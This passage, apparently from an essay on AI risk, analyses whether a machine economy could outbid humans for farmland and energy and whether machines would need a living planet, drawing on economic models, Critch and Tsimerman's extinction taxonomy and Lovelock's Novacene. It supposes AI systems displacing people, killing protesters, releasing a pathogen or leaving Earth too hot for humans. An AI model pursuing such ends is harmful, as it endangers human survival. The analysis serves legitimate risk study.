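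Minerals matter less for human survival. A large machine economy could raise the price of the copper, silicon, lithium and rare earths used in chips, batteries and power lines, but people could live with more expensive phones. Pueyo argues that, with advanced enough technology, energy would become the only resource limit, because someone with enough of it could recover even metals scattered through the environment. That would further increase demand for energy, and so for land. The mineral whose other uses compete most directly with food production is phosphorus, which farmers need as fertiliser and which one common type of battery also contains.

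### Outbidding people without hostility

Machines could exclude farmers by buying the land, and economics suggests when they could afford to. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) sets out the background. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce, and the population grew until an extra person's work produced only enough to keep that person alive, so wages stayed near subsistence. Factories and machines then multiplied faster than people, labour became the bottleneck, and wages in rich countries rose about twentyfold. If AI and robots could do everything people do, labour would no longer be scarce. Korinek expects land, energy and raw materials to become the bottlenecks instead, and suggests that food, energy and housing could become more expensive relative to wages.

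Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work this out mathematically. Most of their paper assumes that every input except labour can grow without limit. In one extension they add a fixed factor, something that nobody can make more of, such as land, minerals or sunlight. Once machines can replace people in any job where more labour would be useful, output is

$$Y = A\,(C + L)^{\theta}\,T^{1-\theta}$$

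- $Y$ is total output and $A$ is the level of technology.
- $C$ is the number of machines, counted so that one machine does the work of one person.
- $L$ is the number of workers.
- $T$ is the amount of the fixed factor, which we can take to be land.
- $\theta$ is the share of income that goes to machines and workers together. Landowners get the rest.

In a competitive market, each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. The wage is therefore $w = \theta Y/(C+L)$ and the rent for a unit of land is $Q = (1-\theta)Y/T$. Dividing one by the other gives the amount of land that a worker's wage can rent:

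$$\frac{w}{Q} = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\cdot\frac{T}{C+L}$$

The amount of land a wage can rent is inversely proportional to the number of workers, human and machine ($C+L$), however productive the economy becomes. Korinek and Suh give the fixed factor a 10% share of income in their simulation, and at that share a thousandfold rise in $C+L$ would by itself halve the wage and raise the rent about 500-fold.

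Suppose a person needs 0.11 hectares of cropland to live, today's 4.8 billion hectares of farmland are all the land there is, and land takes 10% of income. As a rough estimate, a full wage would no longer rent those 0.11 hectares once machines and workers together numbered about 390 billion, or about 48 for every person alive. If land took 30% of income, the threshold would be about 100 billion. Doubling crop yields would double either threshold, which would allow one more doubling of the machine population. This condition has the same form as the exclusion condition for two species, except that here the mechanism is a market price.

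Korinek and Suh prove that, with a fixed factor and automation approaching every task, wages fall to the return on capital in finite time, even if some tasks always remain that only people can do. They don't discuss subsistence. In their simulation, wages peak after about 10 years and labour is no longer scarce after about 25. In a different extension, machines also speed up invention, and rapid technical progress keeps raising wages. They expect that fixed factors would eventually hold this back too, but they don't combine the two effects in one model. The formula above suggests that, in combination, progress could make clothes, medicine and entertainment almost free while a field kept getting more expensive relative to wages.

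Pueyo argues that if the economy grows enormously but food still depends on limited land, even a large income may buy little to eat. Wages could drop to the minimum needed to survive, or to zero if people were no longer competitive. Pueyo also suggests that people might stay employed because bodies are made of common elements while machines need rare ones. The human body uses only 100 watts, but feeding one worker takes land that could supply 11 kilowatts, so any machine that does the same job on less than 11 kilowatts gets more work out of the land.

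Pueyo briefly mentions a precedent for this kind of outbidding, the role of biofuels in recent famines. Drivers who bought fuel made from maize or palm oil were not hostile to poor people elsewhere, but they could pay more for the crops.

### What a hectare earns

A hectare of solar panels averaging 10 watts per square metre produces 100 kilowatts, or 876 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. Suppose, using round prices for illustration, that panels, upkeep and financing cost $30,000 a year per hectare. Suppose also that a hectare of wheat yields 3.5 tonnes a year, that wheat sells for $220 a tonne, and that the farmer has $200 left to pay for the land after other costs. A person living on wheat alone would eat about 250 kilograms a year.

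| Electricity price per MWh | Revenue from panels | Left to pay for land | Wheat price at which a farmer could match it | Cost of one person's wheat for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $26,300 | Nothing | $220 (no change) | $55 |
| $40 | $35,000 | $5,000 | $1,600 | $400 |
| $60 | $52,600 | $22,600 | $6,600 | $1,650 |

Comparing revenue alone would be misleading. Panels bring in many times the wheat's $770 at every price in the table, but at $30 they lose money and the farmer keeps growing wheat. At a price a few dollars higher, panels are much more profitable than wheat. Cheaper panels would lower the price at which farmers switch. More panels would push the electricity price down, and farmers would stop converting fields once the two uses were equally profitable, unless demand for power kept growing.

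Farming doesn't end when solar panels become a more profitable use of land than crops, because food becomes scarcer and its price rises. Even the highest figure in the last column is affordable for most people in rich countries, but it exceeds the income of the hundreds of millions of people who live on about $3 a day. At today's incomes, expensive electricity would therefore starve the poorest people but only inconvenience the rest. For nearly everyone to be priced out of food, wages would also have to collapse, or electricity would have to be worth far more than $60 when used to run machines. The second condition is plausible, because the chips in an AI data centre cost much more than the power they use, so an owner would pay a high price for electricity rather than leave them idle.

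Buyers already pay far more than farmers can for some fields, although they want the land as a building site rather than for its sunlight. *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers* (Ma, 2026) reports that developers offered Mervin Raudabaugh, a Pennsylvania farmer in his eighties, $60,000 an acre for 261 acres, roughly ten times the average price of American cropland. He instead sold the development rights to a preservation trust for less than $2 million.

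### A future in which farming stops paying

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI might lead to the death of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended it. In their example of an outcome nobody intended, robots become common, then gain legal rights, and by 2030 are earning wages as legal persons. They soon become the main producers and consumers in the world economy, and the majority of the electorate. In region after region, landowners find that covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines pays better than growing food. Food runs short, and pollution that is harmless to machines builds up. People protest, but they have neither money nor votes. The machines kill those who turn violent, and most of the others starve within a few years after farming is abandoned worldwide.

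Critch and Tsimerman present this story as something to prevent, not as a prediction, and they include dates to make it concrete. If people still had incomes, rising food prices would bring some fields back into use, as in the table above. The story therefore works economically only if robots take over nearly all paid work, people are left with almost no land, shares or public support, and governments permit both. The steps about robot property and robot votes matter more than the solar panels, because without them a government elected by hungry people would probably reserve land for crops.

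### What happened to horses

If Anyone Builds It's *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, says the horse population fell by more than 80% from a peak around 1910. The United States had over 25 million horses and mules at about that time and roughly 3 million by 1960. At the peak, farmers grew feed for them on about 90 million acres, which was about a quarter of the country's harvested cropland, or 3 to 4 acres per animal. As tractors, lorries and cars replaced the animals, farmers switched nearly all of that land to food and other crops for people.

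Horse numbers fell although nobody set out to get rid of horses. When a horse's work was no longer worth more than its feed, owners bred fewer horses and sold many for slaughter. Most of the remaining horses are kept because people like them. According to the supplement, even fewer would remain if someone had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper and more fun to ride.

In one way people are worse placed than horses were when cars replaced them. Cars ran on petrol from underground, so they made horses not worth keeping but did not need the meadows that fed them. Solar-powered machines would replace workers and also compete for the farmland that feeds those workers. The more important difference is in people's favour. Unlike horses, they can vote, and they own the farmland, the companies and, for now, the machines.

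### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living

A common reply is that people and AIs would always gain from trading with each other, however capable the AIs became. This rests on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two parties can both gain by specialising even if one of them is better at everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), in which Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, yet both countries save time by trading. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania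 45.

The arithmetic is right, but it compares trade with no trade and assumes that Sylvania's workers survive in both cases. It does not show that their gains from trade would cover the cost of keeping them alive. Suppose a year's wheat costs $400, as in the middle row of the table, and a machine economy would pay at most $300 for a person's labour over that year. Both sides would gain from the exchange, but the person would still starve because the wage would not buy enough food. Korinek makes the related point that horses and people still have comparative advantages over each other, but the engine made horses' work worth much less.

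The example also leaves out the stronger party's other option, taking the weaker party's land. Yudkowsky points out that European settlers in the Americas did not always find trading with the people already there more profitable than taking their land. In the hot dog story, Freedonia saves one hour by trading, but it might save far more if it could use Sylvania's fields itself. Trade protects the weaker party only when the stronger party respects its property, or when the weaker party's work is worth more than everything it occupies.

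### Land ownership, law and human work

If people own the land, the outbidding argument partly reverses, because higher rents make them richer. There are about 0.59 hectares of farmland per person, and a plant diet takes about 0.11. If everyone owned an equal share, they could each keep enough to feed themselves and rent the other four-fifths to machines at a high price. Korinek likewise thinks a small share of the extra output from AI would be enough to make up for lost wages. Leaving people a fifth of the world's farmland would also delay a growing machine economy only slightly, by about a third of the time it takes to double.

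But people don't own equal shares of land and capital. Most city dwellers own no farmland, many farmers rent, and a large part of the world's population has almost no savings. Without redistribution, a few landowners would do very well and everyone else would face the prices in the table. Pueyo doubts that even owners of capital would be safe, because in a market with almost no legal limits, firms that paid nothing to human shareholders could reinvest more and outgrow firms that paid them. Payments to households would then shrink towards zero. That conclusion depends on firms maximising growth and governments not interfering. Shareholders who could still dismiss the management would presumably object before payments fell that low.

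Governments can also keep land for food by law. The United States already evaluates the conversion of important farmland, which includes prime farmland and land of state or local importance. USDA's *Farmland Protection Policy Act Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists the areas evaluated since 2008. The act covers projects with federal involvement and does not stop a private owner from selling to a developer. Zoning and permanent restrictions, like the one Raudabaugh accepted on his farm, are stronger. The Henderson County case shows that residents can defeat a rich buyer when local politics gives them a say. Laws are strongest early on, partly because developed land seldom returns to crops and partly because they depend on who controls the legislature. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, farmland protection would fail once robot voters outnumbered human voters.

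Work for people may also last longer than the simple models suggest. Korinek expects some of the reasons to fade. Companies need time to build and install machines, robots have to learn skills that nobody has written down, customers distrust them at first, and the law requires human judges, doctors and company officers. Others may last longer. People may want a human therapist or priest, football fans want to watch humans play, and someone has to judge whether AI systems are acting in line with human values. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society chooses to keep human "nostalgic jobs", and show that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. But in their simulation, a country that held back automation to protect wages eventually gave up almost all of its potential output. A rival that automated fully would be far richer and could outbid it for imported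 food.

Most nostalgic jobs also need human customers. Machines would have no obvious reason to pay for a human priest or a football match, so people would have to. A priest could make a living from a congregation that owned land, but would be as financially vulnerable as the congregation if its members lived only on wages.

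## How far needing ecosystems restrains people

Laws and land ownership protect people's food only while governments uphold them. The harm that comes back to people when they ruin an ecosystem restrains them without any law. How much it matters that an AI might lack this restraint depends on how strong it is in people. (Machines may share the need for living things in part, but suppose for now that they don't.)

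Suppose an action earns someone a gain of $b$ and causes total damage of $D$ after $T$ years. If a share $s$ of the damage falls on that person and the interest rate is $i$, a purely selfish person holds back only if

$$\frac{s\,D}{(1+i)^T} > b$$

The left side is the damage that falls back on those who cause it, discounted because it comes later. At 8% interest, a loss 50 years away counts for about a forty-seventh of its size. $D$ is smaller if people can find a substitute for what they lose. The value of $s$ is zero for an AI that doesn't need ecosystems and above zero for people, though often only slightly.

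### Pollinators, vultures and soil

About three-quarters of the types of food crop people grow benefit from pollinators, and these crops make up 35% of the tonnage, according to Our World in Data's *How much of the world's food production is dependent on pollinators* (2021). Most of them would still yield something without insects, and wheat, rice and maize don't need them at all. Total crop output would therefore fall by only about 5% in rich countries and 8% in poorer ones, though this may now be nearer 10% because farmers grow more of the dependent crops. The world would lose nearly all its cocoa and Brazil nuts, and diets would be short of vitamins, but most calories would remain.

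Farmers are best placed to prevent even this moderate loss, but as a group they would not bear it. *The economic, agricultural, and food security repercussions of a wild pollinator collapse* (Feuerbacher, Kempen and colleagues, 2025) models the loss of all Europe's wild pollinators by 2030, with managed honeybees surviving. In this scenario, European crop yields fall by 7.8% and the price of pollinator-dependent crops rises by 18.6%. Because crop prices rise by more than yields fall, European farmers as a group end up better off. Consumers bear the loss, and the net cost to the world is €34 billion a year, or about 0.05% of its GDP. A farmer who killed the insects on only one farm would still lose money, because crop prices would not change.

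Damage to an ecosystem can also harm people in ways nobody foresaw. The American Economic Association's *The costs of species extinction* (2024) explains that Indian farmers accidentally poisoned the country's vultures by treating cattle with a painkiller called diclofenac, which killed the birds that ate the carcasses. EPIC India's *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* reports that dog numbers then grew, sales of rabies vaccine jumped and water quality worsened in the affected districts. Frank and Sudarshan, the economists who studied the collapse, estimate that it raised human death rates by more than 4%, and they value the damage at $69.4 billion a year. Anthropocene Magazine's *How does the loss of vultures lead to 500000 people dying* (2024) puts the death toll at 500,000.

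India has since banned diclofenac and several similar drugs for use in animals, yet Anthropocene Magazine reports that undercover checks still find banned drugs widely on sale. The inequality explains why, since $D$ is enormous but a farmer with a sick cow gets the whole benefit of the drug and suffers almost none of the harm.

People depend on soil more completely than on any other part of the biosphere. They get more than 99% of their calories from the land, and if soil lost all its living things, land-based food production would stop, according to *Human Impact on the Biosphere*, a chapter of the review of biodiversity economics that the British Treasury commissioned from the economist Partha Dasgupta. Even so, about 80% of the world's farmland has moderate to severe erosion. Topsoil takes decades to wash away, and one year's loss barely shows in the harvest. This dependence may not last,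 since people would need less soil if they could eat protein from bacteria that live on hydrogen. An AI that invented such substitutes would also weaken people's selfish reason to look after the land.

### Putting a price on ecosystems

In *Changes in the global value of ecosystem services*, Costanza, de Groot and colleagues (2014) estimated that everything ecosystems do for people was worth $125 trillion in 2011, compared with a world GDP of $75 trillion. They multiplied the area of each kind of ecosystem, such as tropical forest or coral reef, by an average value per hectare from local studies. The total is very sensitive to those studies. The value of a hectare of reef rose from about $8,000 a year in their 1997 estimate to $352,000 in this one, because new studies counted storm protection and recreation. Individual estimates for reefs range from $37,000 to $2.1 million per hectare per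 year.

Critics have objected that the total value of ecosystems must be infinite, since nobody could live without them. Costanza and colleagues reply that they measure what nature contributes at present, just as national accounts measure what farming contributes, although the economy would collapse without food. Critics have also objected that the total can't exceed GDP, since people can't pay more than they earn. Costanza and colleagues reply that many of the benefits are never bought or sold, so GDP doesn't limit their value.

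The Dasgupta Review makes a deeper objection in its opening chapter, *Nature as an Asset*, which calls the 1997 total of $33 trillion "misplaced quantification" because if the biosphere were destroyed, nobody would be left to receive the money. On this view, only changes to the biosphere have a meaningful value. The chapter makes the same point about small totals. Pollination adds £510–690 million a year to British farming, about 5% of farm output and 0.03% of GDP, but we can't infer from either percentage what losing the insects would do. This seems right, and it weakens the comparison with farming, because farming's share of GDP is also a poor guide to how much harm its loss would do.

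Estimates of changes in ecosystem services are the useful ones for judging restraint. Costanza and colleagues calculate that changes in land use between 1997 and 2011 reduced the yearly flow of services by $4.3 trillion using the old values per hectare, or $20.2 trillion using the new ones. The higher figure is about a quarter of world GDP in 2011, yet GDP grew by more than 60% over those years. Either the estimate is too high, or most of the loss was in things that GDP leaves out. Either way, the people who cleared the land paid little of the cost.

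*The Economics of Biodiversity* (Dasgupta, 2021) reports that the value of natural capital (the stock of natural resources) per person fell by nearly 40% between 1992 and 2014, while machines, buildings and other produced capital doubled. Population growth explains over half of that fall, since the total stock shrank by only about a fifth. The estimate covers only minerals, fossil fuels, farmland, timber and fisheries, so it misses pollinators and soil life. Dasgupta also explains why needing ecosystems restrains people only weakly. A company cannot charge everyone who benefits from a wetland that prevents floods, so it invests in farms and plantations instead. Governments make this worse by spending $4–6 trillion a year on subsidies for using nature.

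### Ozone and cod

People's need for a healthy planet has sometimes restrained them. CFCs, chemicals once used in fridges and spray cans, drift up to the ozone layer and destroy the ozone that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. More ultraviolet light causes more skin cancer and lowers the yields of some crops. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the layer over Antarctica each spring, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, committing them to cut production. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out, and every country joined. Use of the chemicals has fallen by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

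Self-interest was enough here. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost Americans about $21 billion, and that they would gain more than $1.3 trillion even if no other country took part. By that estimate, $sD$ was more than 60 times $b$ for the United States alone. It also helped that a handful of companies made most of the CFCs and could sell the replacements, and that the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

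The cod stock off Newfoundland, by contrast, collapsed. Large trawlers, many of them European, raised the catch to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, far more than the stock could replace. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, so one government could limit nearly all the fishing. But its scientists overestimated the number of fish, partly because the remaining cod gathered in dense shoals and trawlers could still fill their nets. When the scientists corrected the estimate in 1989 and advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes, the government set 235,000, because a deeper cut would have closed fish plants and put people out of work. By 1992 the spawning stock had fallen to around 1% of its earlier size. The government closed the fishery, and some 30,000 people lost their jobs. A small commercial cod fishery reopened only in 2024.

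Newfoundland depended on cod about as heavily as any place depends on one species, and the harm from overfishing came within a few years, but this didn't prevent it. Any boat that caught less would have left more fish for the others, and a minister who cut the quota would have caused certain job losses immediately to avoid uncertain ones later. People elsewhere hardly noticed the collapse and bought other white fish. Within a few years, Newfoundland's crab and shrimp were earning more than the cod had.

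### When it pays to sell the last fish

The lack of an owner might explain the cod collapse, but ownership does not always protect a species. In *The Primitive Hunter Culture, Pleistocene Extinction, and the Rise of Agriculture* (1975), Vernon Smith made a similar argument about the mammoth and other large animals that died out in prehistory. They were easy to hunt, valuable to kill and slow to breed, and because nobody owned them, no hunter gained by sparing one. A single owner would gain by sparing animals that bred, but in 1973 the Canadian mathematician Colin Clark, who had the blue whale in mind, showed that such an owner might still do best to kill them all.

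If a fish stock grows by at most 3% a year, a tonne worth $1,000 that is left in the sea becomes at most 1.03 tonnes, worth $1,030, after a year. If the owner sells the tonne and invests the money at 8%, it becomes $1,080. Selling earns more, and the same comparison applies to every remaining tonne.

In the general case, let $N$ be the stock, $K$ the sea's carrying capacity, $r$ the maximum growth rate and $i$ the interest rate. The stock grows each year by

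$$F(N) = rN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

and one extra tonne left in the sea adds $F'(N) = r(1-2N/K)$ tonnes a year to that growth. The owner should keep the tonne only if $F'(N)$ is at least $i$. But $F'(N)$ is never more than $r$, so if $r$ is below $i$ there is no size at which the stock is worth keeping. For a full stock of 100,000 tonnes, with 3% growth and 8% interest, the owner's choices look like this:

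| Plan | Cash now | Yearly income from the growth | Total value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell half, then catch only the growth | $50 million | $750,000 | $59 million |
| Sell 90%, then catch only the growth | $90 million | $270,000 | $93 million |
| Sell everything | $100 million | Nothing | $100 million |

At 1% interest the best plan would be to keep a third of the stock, worth $133 million in all.

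The result depends on several assumptions, and real cases often break them.

- **The price stays the same.** *Nature as an Asset* gives the general rule that an asset's return is its own growth plus the rise in its price. If the owner expected the price of fish to rise by 5% a year, that would make up the gap between 3% and 8%. But the price would have to double every 14 years, and buyers would probably switch to something else.
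- **Selling a lot at once does not lower the price.** If it does, the owner sells slowly. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, find that extinction is then best only when the stock is already small.
- **The last fish are cheap to catch.** If costs rise without limit as fish get scarce, the last ones are never worth chasing. On this ground Sinn (1982) argues that even a very slow-growing species should survive. If costs rise but the last fish still sells at a profit, interest above twice the growth rate is enough for extinction under the usual cost curves, and 8% is more than twice 3%. Costs may hardly rise at all for fish that gather in shoals, or for a rare species that boats catch along with a common one.
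- **The stock is worth only its sale price.** *Discounting, ethics, and options for maintaining biodiversity and ecosystem integrity* makes this criticism of comparing a tree with money in the bank, since the tree also does work in its ecosystem. A selfish owner would count that work only if the owner benefited from it.

Even a low interest rate may not save a species. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) shows that if a population can't recover below some minimum size, an owner whose stock is small enough does best to harvest it to extinction at any interest rate.

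Clark's result also suggests that faster economic growth would do more harm to living things. If AI made investments far more profitable, interest rates would probably rise. A fish stock that can grow by 20% a year is worth keeping when interest is 8%, but not when it is 25%. Human owners would then have a reason to harvest and sell off forests and fish stocks that are now more profitable to keep.

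### Protection for functions, and for people who share the air

Because people need ecosystems, they tend to protect functions that have no substitute, provided that they feel the loss soon. Ozone met both conditions. Soil has no substitute, but people don't feel its loss soon enough. They felt the loss of cod soon, but cod had substitutes. This need gives any single species little protection, because another can usually do its job, or because people find out too late that none can, as with the vultures. If humans were the weaker species, an AI's need for ecosystems would give it no reason to keep them, because ecosystems would mostly do better without people.

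Dependence protects people from one another more reliably. *Nature as an Asset* explains that people who pollute the air or a river cannot choose whom they harm, because wind and water carry the pollution. Fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests spread around the world and got into the milk that children drank in the countries that ran them. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. They kept testing underground, where most of the fallout stayed in the rock, so they gave up only the tests that poisoned their own people as well as others.

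This protection is uneven. According to the same chapter, damage to nature in distant countries has little effect on people in rich ones, who can buy elsewhere. Rich countries can also spend more on adapting to a hotter climate, so they bear less of the damage from their own emissions than poorer countries do. But no group of people can do without breathable air, and none can be sure of escaping a highly contagious disease. A government that wanted to use such a disease as a weapon would first need a vaccine for its own population and would have to trust that the germ would not mutate, whereas an AI could release it without a vaccine.

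## Would machines need a living planet?

An AI would escape harm from a ruined ecosystem only if its hardware could work without living things. The British chemist James Lovelock thought it could not, and argued in *Novacene* (2019) that intelligent machines would protect life on Earth out of self-interest.

### Lovelock's case

Lovelock expected AI to give rise to self-sufficient electronic beings, which he called cyborgs although they would contain no flesh. In an extract in *James Lovelock at 100* (2019), he explains that the sun grows hotter as it ages, and that plants on land and in the sea have kept the Earth cool by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Electronics might in theory work at up to 200°C, but he puts the practical limit for machines on this planet near 50°C, about the same as for organic life. He argues that the machines would therefore have to keep the Earth cool, would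 see that organic life was the available way to do it, and would be eager to keep humans as collaborators.

The 50°C limit comes from the oceans, not from the electronics. In *Gaia's Fever*, Lovelock puts it at 47°C and explains that beyond this point, warmer seas would give off more water vapour, which would trap more heat and warm the seas further. The Earth would pass through a stage of scalding steam that dissolves rock, and end up like Venus.

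Lovelock (2020), in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, says that people need not be afraid because "initially at least" the machines will need the organic world, but he does not think this protection will last. Later in the book, he suggests that the machines might leave for Mars or remake the Earth to suit themselves, because oxygen is a nuisance to them and there is too much water for their comfort. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," he writes, and he doesn't expect the machines to grieve for us. Powell (2019), in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, gives examples of the remaking, such as trees that bear batteries instead of fruit.

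It is unclear how long "initially" would be. Powell reports that the age of machines might last a billion years. Appleyard, who edited the book, says in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* that Lovelock gave it about a century.

### Gaia and Daisyworld

The argument rests on Gaia theory, which Lovelock developed in the 1970s with the biologist Lynn Margulis. It treats living things and their surroundings as one system that keeps the climate and the air tolerable for life. Biologists objected that organisms cannot plan for the good of a planet. Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson replied with a model that involves no planning.

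Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, imagine a cloudless planet with two kinds of daisy. Black daisies reflect 25% of the sunlight that hits them, white daisies 75% and bare ground 50%. Both kinds grow best at 22.5°C and do not grow below 5°C or above 40°C.

$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = a_i\,\big(x\,\beta(T_i) - \gamma\big), \qquad \beta(T_i) = 1 - 0.003265\,(22.5 - T_i)^2$$

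$$T_i = T + 20\,(A - A_i)$$

- $a_i$ is the share of the planet that daisies of colour $i$ cover, and $x$ is the share still bare.
- $\beta$ is the growth rate and $\gamma$ the death rate, which is 0.3.
- $T_i$ is the temperature where those daisies grow, and $T$ is the planet's average temperature.
- $A_i$ is the share of sunlight the daisies reflect, and $A$ is the share the whole planet reflects.

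The temperature control follows in four steps.

1. If both kinds survive in steady numbers, growth balances death for each, so $x\beta = \gamma$. They share the same bare ground, so their growth rates must be equal.
2. Black daisies are always 20 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 10 degrees warmer than white ones. Two temperatures 10 degrees apart give equal growth only if they lie evenly around the optimum, so the black daisies sit at 27.5°C and the white ones at 17.5°C, however bright the sun is.
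3. Putting the black daisies' numbers into the last equation gives $T = 32.5 - 20A$.
4. When the sun brightens, every patch starts to warm. That takes black daisies further from their optimum and white ones closer to it, so white daisies spread, $A$ rises and the planet cools.

In the Daisyworld model, according to Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008), black and white daisies both survive while the sun's brightness is between 0.75 and 1.38 times its standard value. As the sun brightens across that range, a lifeless planet would warm from about 6°C to 52°C, but the average temperature with daisies falls from about 26°C to 20°C. If the sun gets much brighter, the white daisies die too and the temperature jumps. The daisies can return only after the sun dims well below the brightness that killed them.

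Watson and Lovelock warn that their Daisyworld model does not represent the Earth. Wood and colleagues call it a special case, because a trait that cools a white daisy also cools the planet, and in nature an organism's local and global effects seldom match in this way. Weber and Robinson, in *Daisyworld homeostasis and the earth system*, add that the result depends on how the model moves heat around, and that daisies which adapt to the prevailing temperature no longer hold it steady. The Earth's long record of tolerable temperatures does not settle whether life keeps the climate stable. Watson later suggested, according to *Our Cyborg Progeny*, a review of *Novacene* in the *London Review of Books*, that complex life could only have evolved on a planet whose climate happened to stay stable.

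In the Daisyworld model, daisies regulate the planet's temperature only because they grow badly when it is too hot or too cold. Suppose black solar panels arrived that spread equally well at 10°C and 60°C. They would cover the bare ground and warm the planet, and heat would not limit their spread until long after the daisies were dead. A machine population could thus take over the land without its growth regulating the temperature, so it would have to do so deliberately.

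### How much cooling life does

On the real Earth, life affects the temperature mainly through carbon dioxide, and it does so at two very different speeds.

The slow process starts with volcanoes, which release very roughly 0.4 billion tonnes of the gas a year. Rain absorbs some of it, reacts with rock, and washes the carbon into the sea, where it ends up as limestone. These reactions go faster in a warmer world, so the Earth would have a thermostat of sorts even without life. Roots, fungi and microbes make the rock dissolve faster. If they died, carbon dioxide would build up until the extra warmth made up for their absence. On commonly used values, each degree of warming, together with the carbon dioxide that causes it, speeds up the reactions by about 15%. If life speeds them up by a factor $f$, the planet without life would be warmer by about

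$$\Delta T \approx \frac{\ln f}{0.14}$$

| How much life speeds up rock weathering | Extra warming without life | Average temperature, starting from 15°C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5°C | 20°C |
| 10 times | 16°C | 31°C |
| 100 times | 33°C | 48°C |

Comparisons of planted and bare ground mostly find factors between 2 and 10. By this rough calculation, reaching Lovelock's limit of 47°C would require a factor near 100. But he also speculates that 30°C might be a tipping point beyond which heating reinforces itself, and the middle row reaches that temperature. Either way, the warming would take hundreds of thousands of years.

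Life can affect the climate quickly through the carbon it stores. Plants and soils hold about 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon. If the forests died and all the plant and soil matter rotted or burned, carbon dioxide in the air would roughly triple before the oceans absorbed much of it, and the world would warm by about 5°C within decades or a few centuries. Plankton may also cool the planet by helping clouds to form, an idea called the CLAW hypothesis. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) compares this with the white daisies in the Daisyworld model. Nobody has a firm figure for the size of the cooling.

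The sun's brightening, Lovelock's main worry, is much slower than either. The sun's output rises by about 1% every 100 million years, so one doubling of carbon dioxide warms the Earth as much as about 170 million years of brightening. Plants may also last longer than he thought. Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) describes a paper that takes 65°C as the limit for land plants, because one grass survives that temperature in hot ground with the help of a fungus. On that basis, plants could keep speeding up rock weathering until the Earth started to lose its oceans.

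### What heat costs a machine

Electronic components can work at higher temperatures than organisms can, so Lovelock is wrong, as he partly admits, to claim that organic and electronic life have nearly the same limit. *Some like it hot* gives upper growth limits of 55°C for eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, 72°C for bacteria that live on light and 121°C for the hardiest microbes. People die after some hours in humid heat of about 35°C. Ordinary servers take in air at up to 35 or 45°C, and their chips often run at 70 to 90°C. Some chips made for cars work in surroundings at 125°C, and NASA engineers have run simple silicon carbide circuits for more than a year at 500°C.

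Hotter surroundings make machines slightly less efficient. A power plant with steam at 600°C can turn at most 67% of its heat into work when its surroundings are at 15°C, and 63% when they are at 50°C. Solar panels lose about 0.35% of their output per degree, so 35 degrees of warming would reduce their output by about 12%.

A cold climate saves less energy when a data centre's cooling is already efficient. The Ecologist's *Gaia, cyborgs and the memory industry* says cooling can take some 40% of a data centre's energy. The best operators use less than 10% on it, and some recent AI servers accept cooling water at 45°C, so a cold climate saves them little energy.

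In the far future, cold could matter more for the computing itself. Erasing one bit of information takes at least

$$E = k\,T \ln 2$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature in kelvin, which counts from absolute zero. At 50°C this minimum is 12% higher than at 15°C, and present chips use many thousands of times the minimum anyway. Refrigerators do not get round it. Pumping the heat from a cold chip at $T_c$ out to surroundings at $T_h$ multiplies the energy bill by at least $T_h/T_c$, which brings the total back to $kT_h \ln 2$. The cold has to be there for nothing, as it is in deep space, where the minimum is about a hundred times lower than on Earth.

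Machines have good reason to avoid a planet so hot that its oceans turn to steam, but almost no reason to prefer an average temperature of 15°C to one of 25°C. At 25°C, much of today's farmland would fail, and large parts of the tropics would at times be too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors. An AI that controlled the climate only to protect its hardware could therefore leave the Earth too hot for people.

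### Replacing the cooling

Lovelock concedes that machines could also cool the planet without plants. In BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, he suggests that they might put up mirrors, and Powell reports that they might cover large areas of the ground with them.

Mirrors on the ground would be a poor way to cool the Earth, because they would cover land an AI might want for solar panels. A doubling of carbon dioxide traps about 4 extra watts per square metre, averaged over the whole Earth. If each square metre of mirror sent an extra 75 watts back to space, averaged over the year, cancelling one doubling would take about 27 million square kilometres of mirrors, roughly three times the area of the Sahara.

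Machines could cool the planet without using land by putting particles high in the air. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it released about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. To cancel the 5°C of warming from dead forests, machines would have to release roughly ten eruptions' worth every year, indefinitely, because the particles fall out of the air. Aircraft could carry that much if someone built enough of them.

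Machines could take over life's slow removal of carbon from the air with relatively little energy. Present designs use roughly 2 megawatt-hours to capture a tonne of carbon dioxide, so capturing everything that volcanoes emit would take about 800 terawatt-hours a year, less than 3% of the world's electricity. But recapturing the carbon from all plants and soils, if it were released, would take about 500 years of the world's present electricity supply.

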